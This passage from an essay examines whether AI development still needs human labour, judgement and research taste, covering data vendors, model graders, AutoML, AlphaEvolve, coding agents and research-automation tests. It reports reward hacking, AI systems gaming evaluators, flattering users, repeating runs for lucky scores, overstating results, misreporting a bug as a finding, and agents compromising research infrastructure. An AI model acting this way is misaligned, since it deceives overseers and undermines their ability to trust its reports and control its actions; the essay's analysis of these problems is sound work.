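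Chinese AI laboratories also pay American data-labelling firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with them.

These large sums buy a small amount of human labour. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). That is roughly $410 million for the half-year. Mercor says it has more than five million experts in its network, but an equal split would give them only about $82 each, so most can have done little or no paid work. At an average of $50 to $100 an hour, the money would pay for the equivalent of 4,000 to 8,000 full-time workers.

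Expertise is also not the main cost of making AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the leading laboratories to spend more than $10 billion on data this year, according to *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (许). Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). The laboratories could pay their experts much more before the cost slowed them down.

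### Continuing need or a last round of recording

Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. Every company has its own systems and standards, which models have not learned in advance, so he expects a growing need for people to write tests of them. Foody is Mercor's chief executive and was announcing $750 million of new investment, so he has a financial interest in this claim. But plenty of work remains untested. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that public tests cover 924 of 18,797 job tasks, or about 5%. The true figure is higher, since laboratories also have private tests.

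Experts may instead be recording what they know for the last time. Workers tire, but a laboratory can reuse the same rubric on its next model. Demand for one kind of label has already faded. Scale cut about 200 employees and 500 contractors in July 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees* reported, although it had also just lost some customers' trust when its founder left for Meta. According to 茄子, some researchers also believe that practice environments could replace human feedback in certain cases.

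Mercor's own forecasts are partly consistent with a shrinking role for people. It expects model makers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from 91%, so their spending with Mercor would fall unless its total revenue grew more than 2.7-fold. It also expects its gross margin to rise from 33% to 56%, which would leave 44 cents of each dollar of revenue for contractors and other direct costs, compared with 67 cents now. However, companies often give investors optimistic margin forecasts, and selling more software would also raise the margin.

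Software engineering may be the best test of which account is right. If experts had only a fixed stock of knowledge to pass on, spending should end first in the fields with the most tests. Computing and mathematics is among the best-covered job families on Mercor's map, with 29 of 36 occupations covered, but SemiAnalysis reports that a single good software-engineering task can sell for more than $10,000. Laboratories seem to want harder tasks once models can do the old ones.

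The 2026 figures show that laboratories still need human work, though of a different kind from the labelling of ten years ago. Like the bulk purchases of old books, the figures do not show strict dependence, because a laboratory would pay $10,000 for a task that made its model only somewhat better than a rival's.

### Where no program can check

An automatic check requires someone to specify in advance what counts as success. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it could not easily tell whether they were correct. Developers can now get around this problem with proof-checking languages such as Lean, which let a computer verify every step, but other limits on automatic checking have been harder to overcome.

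Guo and colleagues found it hard to construct dependable rewards for writing, so they relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

Taste and ethics are also difficult because people disagree about them. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so there was no agreed set of correct answers to train against. DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers marked "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. A model can learn to apply those guidelines very consistently, but its consistency doesn't show whether the guidelines are too strict or too lax.

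Slow results make training difficult even when everyone agrees on what success means. Slow software tests limited how much reinforcement learning DeepSeek could do on engineering tasks, so R1 improved little on them. Laboratories have since invested heavily in training environments for software engineering. But a research agenda or a company's reorganisation may take years to succeed or fail, which is too long for any training run. People can give an early opinion, but it may be wrong, and a model trained on such opinions learns to predict them instead of the outcome.

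### Models as graders

Developers can ask a model to judge such work. This is easiest when the model can compare the answer with something, such as a reference solution or an expert's rubric. When it has to decide for itself which answer is better, its errors matter more, because training on its judgements repeats them.

Models may make well-known errors when judging answers, such as favouring the first answer or the longer one. DeepSeek shuffled the order of each pair and made sure the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. Averaging several judgements reduces random errors and the effect of order, but not a bias that appears in every judgement.

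One such bias is a model's preference for its own work. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the favouritism grew. Those models are old now, and newer graders may be fairer. But companies often use one model to train another that is closely related to it. DeepSeek used V3 as a judge in training R1, and both came from the same base model. If V3 favoured the style the two models shared, R1 would have learned more of that style, and the higher scores from V3 would have looked like progress.

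In the final stage of training, R1's ArenaHard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6. The reward model for that stage was trained on V3's judgements, which used ArenaHard's prompt format. R1's score on following explicit instructions, which a program checks, rose only from 78.1 to 83.3 in the same stage. R1 probably did become more helpful, but some of the larger gains on the two model-judged benchmarks may have come from learning to write answers that model judges rate highly.

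A model can also learn to exploit its grader's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. If a reward model slightly overrates confident answers, thousands of rounds of training will produce a very confident model. Guo and colleagues saw signs of reward hacking when they trained for longer on model-based preference rewards, so they used those rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

People can misjudge answers too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, after training had given extra weight to their thumbs-up ratings. Human judgement is still a useful check on graders because people make different mistakes from the model they are judging. A grader trained to imitate people learns to repeat their mistakes and also makes others of its own.

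### Fewer judgements with more influence

AI development could continue without human judges, though not without electricity. A developer could let models grade one another indefinitely, and their scores would probably keep rising, but there would no longer be any assurance that a higher score meant a better answer by any standard except the grader's. The need for human judges therefore does little to limit AI's capabilities, particularly in mathematics and programming, where a program can judge the answers instead.

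As people make fewer of the choices, each remaining human choice can also affect more comparisons. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 comparisons. If 40 people share the work equally, one careless person makes 2,500 of them, and colleagues' rankings of similar answers partly offset the errors. If a model makes the comparisons using ten principles, each for a tenth of the cases, one badly worded principle affects 10,000 and skews them all in the same direction.

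Anyone can read a published constitution and object to it, which isn't possible when the standard is spread across 100,000 rankings. *Constitutional AI* gives this transparency as one of its aims. It also lists as an advantage that developers can change the model's objective without collecting new labels, but this makes the objective easier to change in secret. A company that wanted its model to favour the company's interests would once have had to give strange instructions to many contractors, any of whom might have refused or told a journalist. Now a few employees could change the grader's instructions and publish the old ones.

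Laboratories have not yet reduced people's role to writing one document and checking a few results. Anthropic, for example, still pays people to compare answers and attack its models. If laboratories do go that far, audits will have many errors to catch. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a hidden security flaw and the grader rewards it anyway. In a training run the size of R1-Zero's, that would be about 530 rewarded answers. An auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen answers would have about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of seeing none of them. Auditors would need to look where they suspect such errors, which takes more skill than ranking two answers.

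## Engineering and experiments, from AutoML to AI agents

Training a model on human text and judgements requires software. For most of AI's history, people wrote all this software, chose its settings and ran the experiments that showed whether a change had helped. This supports another dependence argument, that AI cannot speed up its own development while every improvement depends on an engineer. Since about 2012, machines have done more and more of the search for better programs, though people still decide where to search and what counts as better.

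### Tuning the settings

A neural network has some settings, called hyperparameters, that training does not adjust. One is the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction to the weights. A bad choice of hyperparameters can ruin a training run, and *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek and Larochelle, 2012) described choosing them as often a "black art" that relied on experience and rules of thumb.

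Their program trains the network with a few different settings and records the scores. From these it estimates how well each untried setting would score and how uncertain that estimate is. It then tries a setting that is either promising or very uncertain, adds the result to its records and repeats. The method matched or beat experts on several kinds of model. But a person still had to list the settings, give a range for each and choose the score. If the best learning rate was outside its range, the program could not find it.

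This is a simple form of AutoML, or automated machine learning. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for automating every step from cleaning the data to designing the network.

### Searching for designs

A network's design, or architecture, is the number of layers it has, what each one computes and how they connect. Researchers had tried to automate this choice since at least the late 1980s, but the idea became popular only after Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program could design a network about as good as the best human ones. Their search works like this:

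1. A small network, the controller, writes a design as a list of choices, one layer at a time.
2. The program builds a network to that design and trains it to recognise small photographs.
3. It tests the network on 5,000 photographs held back from training and turns the accuracy into a reward.
4. It adjusts the controller so that designs scoring above the recent average become more likely, and the controller proposes another.

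In each layer, the network slides small pattern detectors (filters) across the image. The controller chose their height and width independently from 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and their number from 24, 36, 48 or 64. That gives 64 options per layer, so a 15-layer network could take 64^15, or about 10^27, forms, not counting the choice of which layers to connect. Zoph and Le's program trained 12,800 designs, 800 at a time on 800 graphics chips. The best one misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs, compared with 3.74% for a similar human design and 3.46% for another human design in the same comparison.

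Zoph and Le chose the filter sizes, the photographs and the reward. For the reward, they cubed the accuracy, which exaggerates the differences between good designs. An improvement in accuracy from 90% to 95% raises the reward from 0.73 to 0.86.

A program's search space is the set of designs it can choose from. According to White and colleagues, a small space of hand-picked parts makes good designs easy to find but makes finding anything really new less likely. A larger space built from simpler parts could contain something new, but searching it takes much longer.

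The success of these searches may have come mostly from people's choice of search space. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) cites comparisons in which sophisticated search methods often did only slightly better than picking designs at random from the same space. If random picks do nearly as well, the space must already be full of good designs. Later searches for language models also started from a design people had invented, the transformer, which is the type of network behind today's chatbots, and varied the number and width of its layers.

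### Searching for whole algorithms

Real and colleagues tried to automate much more of the process. Their program, AutoML-Zero, searched for complete learning algorithms using 65 basic operations, such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. They picked operations that people typically learn by high school and excluded anything specific to machine learning. Each candidate algorithm had one part to prepare the memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer.

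The search starts with a population of empty programs. In each cycle, it deletes the oldest program, picks ten at random, copies the best of them and makes a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction. In the main experiment, 10,000 processes did this in parallel, and a typical run lasted five days.

In a space like this, only about one random program in ten million was acceptable for a simple task that linear regression can solve, and for harder tasks it could be one in a trillion. Evolution did better than random guessing because it could build on partial successes. It rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to correct each weight in a neural network, although the researchers had limited that experiment to operations used in such networks. With a much longer list of operations, it produced an algorithm that told two types of image apart with 84.1%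 accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a simple neural network designed by people.

The algorithms also adapted to their tasks. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a step that added random noise, a known way to stop a model from memorising its examples. With 800 examples, none of the 30 runs did.

People still chose the operations, the three-part structure, the tasks and the score, and these choices ruled out some discoveries. Each program handled one example at a time, so the search could not find the techniques for batches of examples that the best image models of the time used. The researchers also had to repair the results by hand. An evolved program might set its learning rate equal to another quantity that happened to have a suitable value on the search tasks. Someone had to spot this and substitute an adjustable number before the algorithm would work properly on other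 tasks.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Random changes usually break a program. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system in which a language model writes the changes instead. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function, which is code that scores proposed solutions. The model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a modified version. The system automatically runs and scores each new program, and keeps the good ones for the model to build on in later rounds. Because the model has learned from a lot of human-written code, its changes make sense far more often than random ones, and it can improve programs thousands of lines long.

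Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve how it builds AI. A rule that AlphaEvolve discovered for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also made an important operation in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The operation must have taken only about a twentieth of the training time, so even a 23% speedup had little effect on the total, as Amdahl's law predicts. AlphaEvolve did in days the kind of optimisation that would have taken experts weeks. Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's code changes, so the system slightly sped up the training of the models it runs on.

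A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure, regularly used to design its next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months.

AlphaEvolve cannot change its evaluation function, but it can exploit flaws in how that function is written. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. They note that it sometimes raises its score without solving the problem, for example by returning the wrong type of data.

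Even a correct evaluation function may not be enough. One classic problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Experts found that AlphaEvolve did better on it when they asked for a program that improved an arrangement of spheres within a time limit, rather than taking the more obvious approach of asking for the arrangement itself. Users often discovered what they wanted only after seeing what the system produced, and then had to revise the problem.

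AI now also does part of the work of setting up a search. In the version that Bäuerle and colleagues tested, an assistant turns a plain description into a starting program and an evaluation function, and another agent looks for known ways to cheat. In internal tests, the users' descriptions and the assistant's drafts were sometimes wrong at first, so users do a trial run before starting a search that may last days. A mathematician may no longer have to write the evaluation function, but still has to notice when a high score is meaningless.

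Later systems divide the work in roughly the same way. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) tells users to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a process in which a programmer first supplies instructions, example code and a way to score the results. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) rewrites the small programs that run on graphics chips, which are unusually easy to score. The new version has to compile, give the same answers as the old one and run faster. The system also gives the model error messages and timings that show why an attempt failed.

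### Agents that write most of the code

A coding agent can work without an evaluation function written for the task. An engineer describes the problem, and the agent decides which files to read, what to change and how to test the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the one that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

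Before Anthropic released its agent Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reported that the figure for September was over 90%, citing documents that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) had already quoted leading engineers at both companies in January 2026 who left all their coding to AI.

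Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. The later filing reports a rise of more than 45 times over 2024, but Montoro notes that it does not explain what counts as a contribution. If both figures counted the same thing, each engineer's output would have risen more than fivefold within a few months, and Kwa's formula would put research output at about 6.7 times its old level (√45). At least part of the jump seems more likely to come from a broader definition of a contribution or from wordier code.

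Claude's share of the code is also a poor measure of how much people still write. If an engineer's total output is eight times its 2024 level and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything the engineer produced in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than before. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's work that its records miss, so people may be writing very little.

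Engineers now spend more of their time directing agents and checking the agents' work. Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and Claude now reads every proposed change before the company merges it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. Skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs.

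### Experiments with a fixed goal

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, lists the average results:

| Date | Model | Speed-up over the original code |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9 times |
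| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 times |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times |

A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The test is good evidence that AI has overtaken people at this sort of work, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. Anthropic points out that the possible gain depends on how inefficient the original code is. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training suggests how much smaller the gain may be when experts have already optimised the code.

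AI did less well when it had to improve a model instead of a program. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small language model that has only been pretrained and tries to raise its score on a particular test. Models trained by the best agents scored 25–28% in spring 2026, while those trained by professional researchers scored 51%. The goal is as clear as in the speed test, but an agent has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Clark, who also co-wrote Anthropic's report, concludes that AI can automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it is less clear how much of AI research it can automate.

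Agents have also carried out a whole research project on a question that people set. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The measure was:

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of it in a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings with one another. They recovered 97% of the gap in a total of 800 hours, for about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

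The agents worked roughly ten times as many hours as the two researchers, so the comparison somewhat favors the agents, although a company can add agents far more easily than researchers. The method also did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, as they had chosen the search space and score for AutoML, but the agents designed every experiment.

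### How much help agents need

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the new figure means 24.8 hours of running time for every eight-hour human day, added up over agents that often run at the same time. Because the figure measures only running time, three hours spent on a failed approach count as much as three hours spent solving the problem.

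Researchers at OpenAI also ask one another for help less often. They posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where those questions had gone instead. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for help with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This is more convincing evidence of replacement than running time, because researchers used to get this help from colleagues and now seem to get much of it from agents.

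At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention over the six months before the report. At Anthropic, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026. These figures don't establish that Claude needed less help, because open-ended problems are not necessarily long, and Anthropic counted only corrections, while OpenAI may have counted other kinds of intervention too. Both companies also used AI to classify the results, which may have introduced errors.

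### Whether research could continue without people

Agents now do most of the coding and a growing share of the experimental work at these companies. This is a large change from 2024, and it greatly weakens the argument that AI needs engineers to write its software. But AI research reaches Cotra's adequacy threshold only if it would continue at some pace with no people, and most of these figures come from people and agents working together. The invented research team described earlier could have 90% machine-written code and three agent-workdays per human workday even in its first row, where the agents finish nothing without the researchers.

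The training-speed test and the April project come closer to measuring what agents can do alone. On problems like these, AI has clearly passed adequacy, because it makes progress without human help. But people had already chosen the goal, built the test and decided what counted as success. Planning still made up very little of what OpenAI's agents produced, and people set the company's research priorities.

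A rough calculation shows how much even occasional help could matter. Suppose an agent completes half of its four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and a project consists of ten such tasks, each depending on the one before. The agent's chance of finishing the project without a person is then 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If the agent can tell when a task has failed and try it up to five times, its chance of completing each task rises to 97%, and its chance of finishing the project rises to 73%.

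The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, but real agents may fail in the same way every time. Some human interventions may also have been matters of preference that the agents could have managed without. Still, the calculation suggests that the agents' adequacy depends less on how often they fail than on whether they can recognise their own failures. They can do this well when a program crashes or a test fails, but it is harder when an experiment runs without errors and gives a misleading result, which the AlphaEvolve users had to watch for.

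Adequacy is also a very low standard. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wonders whether tens of thousands of agents writing huge amounts of terrible code might still make a little progress in AI research over several years. Neither Anthropic's report nor OpenAI's describes an attempt to test this.

People also intervene for reasons unrelated to getting the work done. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Without people to stop it, the training would have continued and more experiments would have finished that month, so on Cotra's measure their absence would have counted as a gain.

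## Choosing problems and research directions

Agents now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, but people usually give them the problem. Some people who expect AI to take over engineering therefore make a narrower dependence argument, that AI research will still need people because only people can tell which problems are worth solving. Researchers often call this ability "taste", which also includes knowing which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

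### Four levels of choice

"Choosing the problem" can mean several things. Suppose a laboratory wants its chatbot to make fewer mistakes in arithmetic. A person or a machine has to do each of the following:

1. Carry out a step, such as running a training program with a particular learning rate.
2. Find a method, which means lowering the error rate on an arithmetic test by whatever works.
3. Choose the goal, for example by working on arithmetic this quarter instead of on slow replies.
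4. Judge success, by deciding whether a better test score means that customers get fewer wrong invoices.

Anthropic describes its employees' careers in similar terms. New staff might fix a broken button, more experienced staff might find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior might decide what a team should build next. The company says Claude can now find methods for itself but is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

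The levels overlap, because every method contains smaller goals. An agent that has to lower an error rate might decide to inspect the training data first, which sets its goal for the next hour. AI could therefore take over the choice of goals gradually, starting with decisions that guide an hour of work and moving on to ones that guide a year of work.

### Who makes the decisions now

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. The study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and classify them as planning (what to do, which approach to take or what counted as done) or execution (things like which files to change or which commands to run). The model also attributed each decision to Claude or the user. On average, people made about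 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

The planning category combines methods, goals and standards of success, so Claude's 30% could consist almost entirely of methods. The design also guarantees people a large share, because someone who opens a session already has something in mind. The study leaves out non-interactive use, where Claude probably decides more. It is good evidence of how people divide the work with Claude, but it can't show whether Claude could have done the people's part.

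People's part in the work does seem to matter. When the user seemed to be a novice at the subject, 15% of sessions reached verified success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests. The figure was 28–33% for intermediate users and above, after the researchers adjusted for the kind and value of the work. Being a programmer by profession made little difference. Most of the benefit came from knowing the subject reasonably well, and expertise added only a little more.

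The best figures for AI research come from OpenAI, which sorted its agents' work using a list of tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list has more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI split the tasks that need taste especially finely because people disagree about how soon AI will do them.

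OpenAI classified the tokens its agents produced and found that in January 2026 most went to research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of tokens.

Counting tokens understates planning. If a plan takes 500 tokens and carrying it out takes 500,000, planning is 0.1% of the total even when an agent makes every plan. More informatively, OpenAI states that its people still judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. But this describes who has the authority to decide, and a company might well keep people in charge after its models could make the decisions competently.

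### Picking the next step

Anthropic tested whether Claude models could make good research decisions by comparing their choices with ones its researchers had already made. It used real sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the work. It showed various Claude models only the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

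The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, in 51% of the 129 moments. For Mythos Preview, from April 2026, the figure was 64%.

Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, which are easier to improve on, so these figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

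The two results together give a rough idea of how the models would do on ordinary decisions. Let d be the share of a researcher's decisions that are detours, and suppose the 20% applies to Mythos Preview:

share of decisions on which the model does better = 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

If one in ten of the researcher's decisions is a detour, the model does better than the researcher 24% of the time. It would do better more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the decisions were detours. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model, because it can hardly do better than a strong decision by suggesting the same one.

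However, knowing the ending probably biased the judge towards the model. The judge could see that the researcher's detour failed, but not whether the model's suggestion would have failed too, because nobody had tried it. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more convincing than either figure alone, since both models faced the same moments. It concerns the choice of the next step in an investigation that a person had already decided to begin.

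### A fixed goal and a score

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on weak models supervising strong ones, people chose the goal and left AI agents to find a method. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the score the strong model could reach by learning from correct answers, while the agents closed 97%. If those two scores were 60 and 80, the researchers would have brought the strong model to about 65 and the agents to just over 79.

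Anthropic says the only meaningful role people played was setting the direction. This took very little of the working time, but it had required a good idea. The original worry was that people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are, and an agent can't measure progress on that directly. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI turned the worry into an experiment in which a weak model took the place of people and supervised a stronger one. They measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability a method recovered. Agents could then test one idea after another against that score.

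The score was also an imperfect measure of what people wanted to know. An agent optimizing only for the score would have had no reason to check whether its method worked on Anthropic's large models, and the method did not transfer cleanly to them.

Agents can also fail when they have both a goal and a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI compared their work with a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither agent had seen.

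Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and in their write-ups they overstated how new and useful their techniques were. Later models that had probably read the human paper still failed to match its technique, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem.

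The human standard in this test was much higher than in Anthropic's experiment, because a published technique is one of a whole field's successes. Most research teams given the same chips and the same question might also have found nothing. Still, the test is evidence against the view that people can supply the goals and rely on AI for the methods.

### An open question without a score

Most research questions don't come with a score. To test agents on such questions, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues developed "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They found two good papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper and had it write its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper.

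One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model has changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and GPUs for experiments. They could request reviews from another copy of the model and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the detection paper a 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. The authors also found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own initial ideas.

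The agents struggled when those hypotheses ran into problems. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detection agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, based on small tests on artificial data, though it had about 110 hours left. It then argued that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, a co-author, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

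The agents' own reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human reviewers, and they never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A person with several days left and repeated rejections would probably have started again.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. When they repeated the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software, the model failed in much the same way, though it did find realistic data. Both models are several months old, which matters because models are improving quickly.

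Epoch AI has tested newer models on tasks from its own work, including planning research projects. It grades them against the standard it expects of employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

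In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The code had not crashed, so only someone who wondered why so many answers were missing would have found the mistake.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. If Epoch AI graded both rounds the same way, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose 17 points within weeks. On research tasks, the models still reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

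### Mathematics

AI's success in mathematics shows how far it can go on problems that people have posed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

OpenAI's AI also produced a proof in Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the modern physics of the forces inside atomic nuclei. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, one of them about this theory. Physicists and mathematicians had needed decades of work on the theory before they could state precisely what they wanted proved.

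A conjecture gives an AI a goal, and a proof-checking program can check whether the AI has reached it. But the program can't confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If a definition is slightly wrong, a valid proof may settle a different, much easier question. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of the Yang–Mills proof. The 1,147-page written version was still unreleased.

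AI can do some of the most admired work in a field without having chosen the problem, which limits how much protection people's taste in choosing problems can offer. Mathematicians have published thousands of open problems, and AI can work through them whether or not anyone poses another. AI researchers have also published long lists of things they would like to try. People cannot take these problems and ideas back, just as they cannot take back the archives of human writing.

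### Questions that machines pose

Long before chatbots existed, software was generating questions that mathematicians found worthwhile. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote a program called Graffiti that proposed inequalities about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between points in a connected graph is at most the number of points in the largest set in which no two are joined. The mathematician Fan Chung proved it in 1988, and other Graffiti conjectures led to many more papers.

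Graffiti checked each inequality against a collection of graphs, and later versions kept it only if, for at least one graph, it gave a tighter limit than the program's existing conjectures. This crude test of novelty, which involved no taste in the ordinary sense, was enough to produce some questions worth asking. But Fajtlowicz chose which properties of graphs to compare, and mathematicians picked out the conjectures that deserved a proof.

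Evidence about today's models is more limited. In the shadow evaluations, the researchers were interested in the opening hypotheses and a few minor findings. One potentially interesting surprise was that training a model on a misaligned style of speech alone did not make it misbehave more broadly. But the researchers had supplied the main question, so the agents were posing smaller questions within it.

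*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a more open-ended test, in which the business-school professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to do original academic research. Mowshowitz describes the research as interesting and useful, but this is one informal opinion, with no comparison to questions people might have chosen.

A fairer test would mix research questions from models and from experts, hide who wrote each one, and ask other experts which they would spend a year on. Even this would measure only how good the questions looked to reviewers, who often misjudge people's proposals too.

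### Whether taste can be learned

Anthropic gives two possible readings of this evidence. Research taste may be another skill that models lack at first and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. Or more data and computing power may not be able to produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would have to wait for a new idea about how to build AI.

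The main argument for the second reading is that research choices produce too little clear feedback. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned mathematics from about 5.3 million attempts that a program graded within days or weeks. A laboratory that finished 1,000 research projects a year would need more than 5,000 years to collect as many outcomes. Those outcomes would also be hard to interpret, since a good idea can fail because of a bug, and nobody learns how another project would have turned out.

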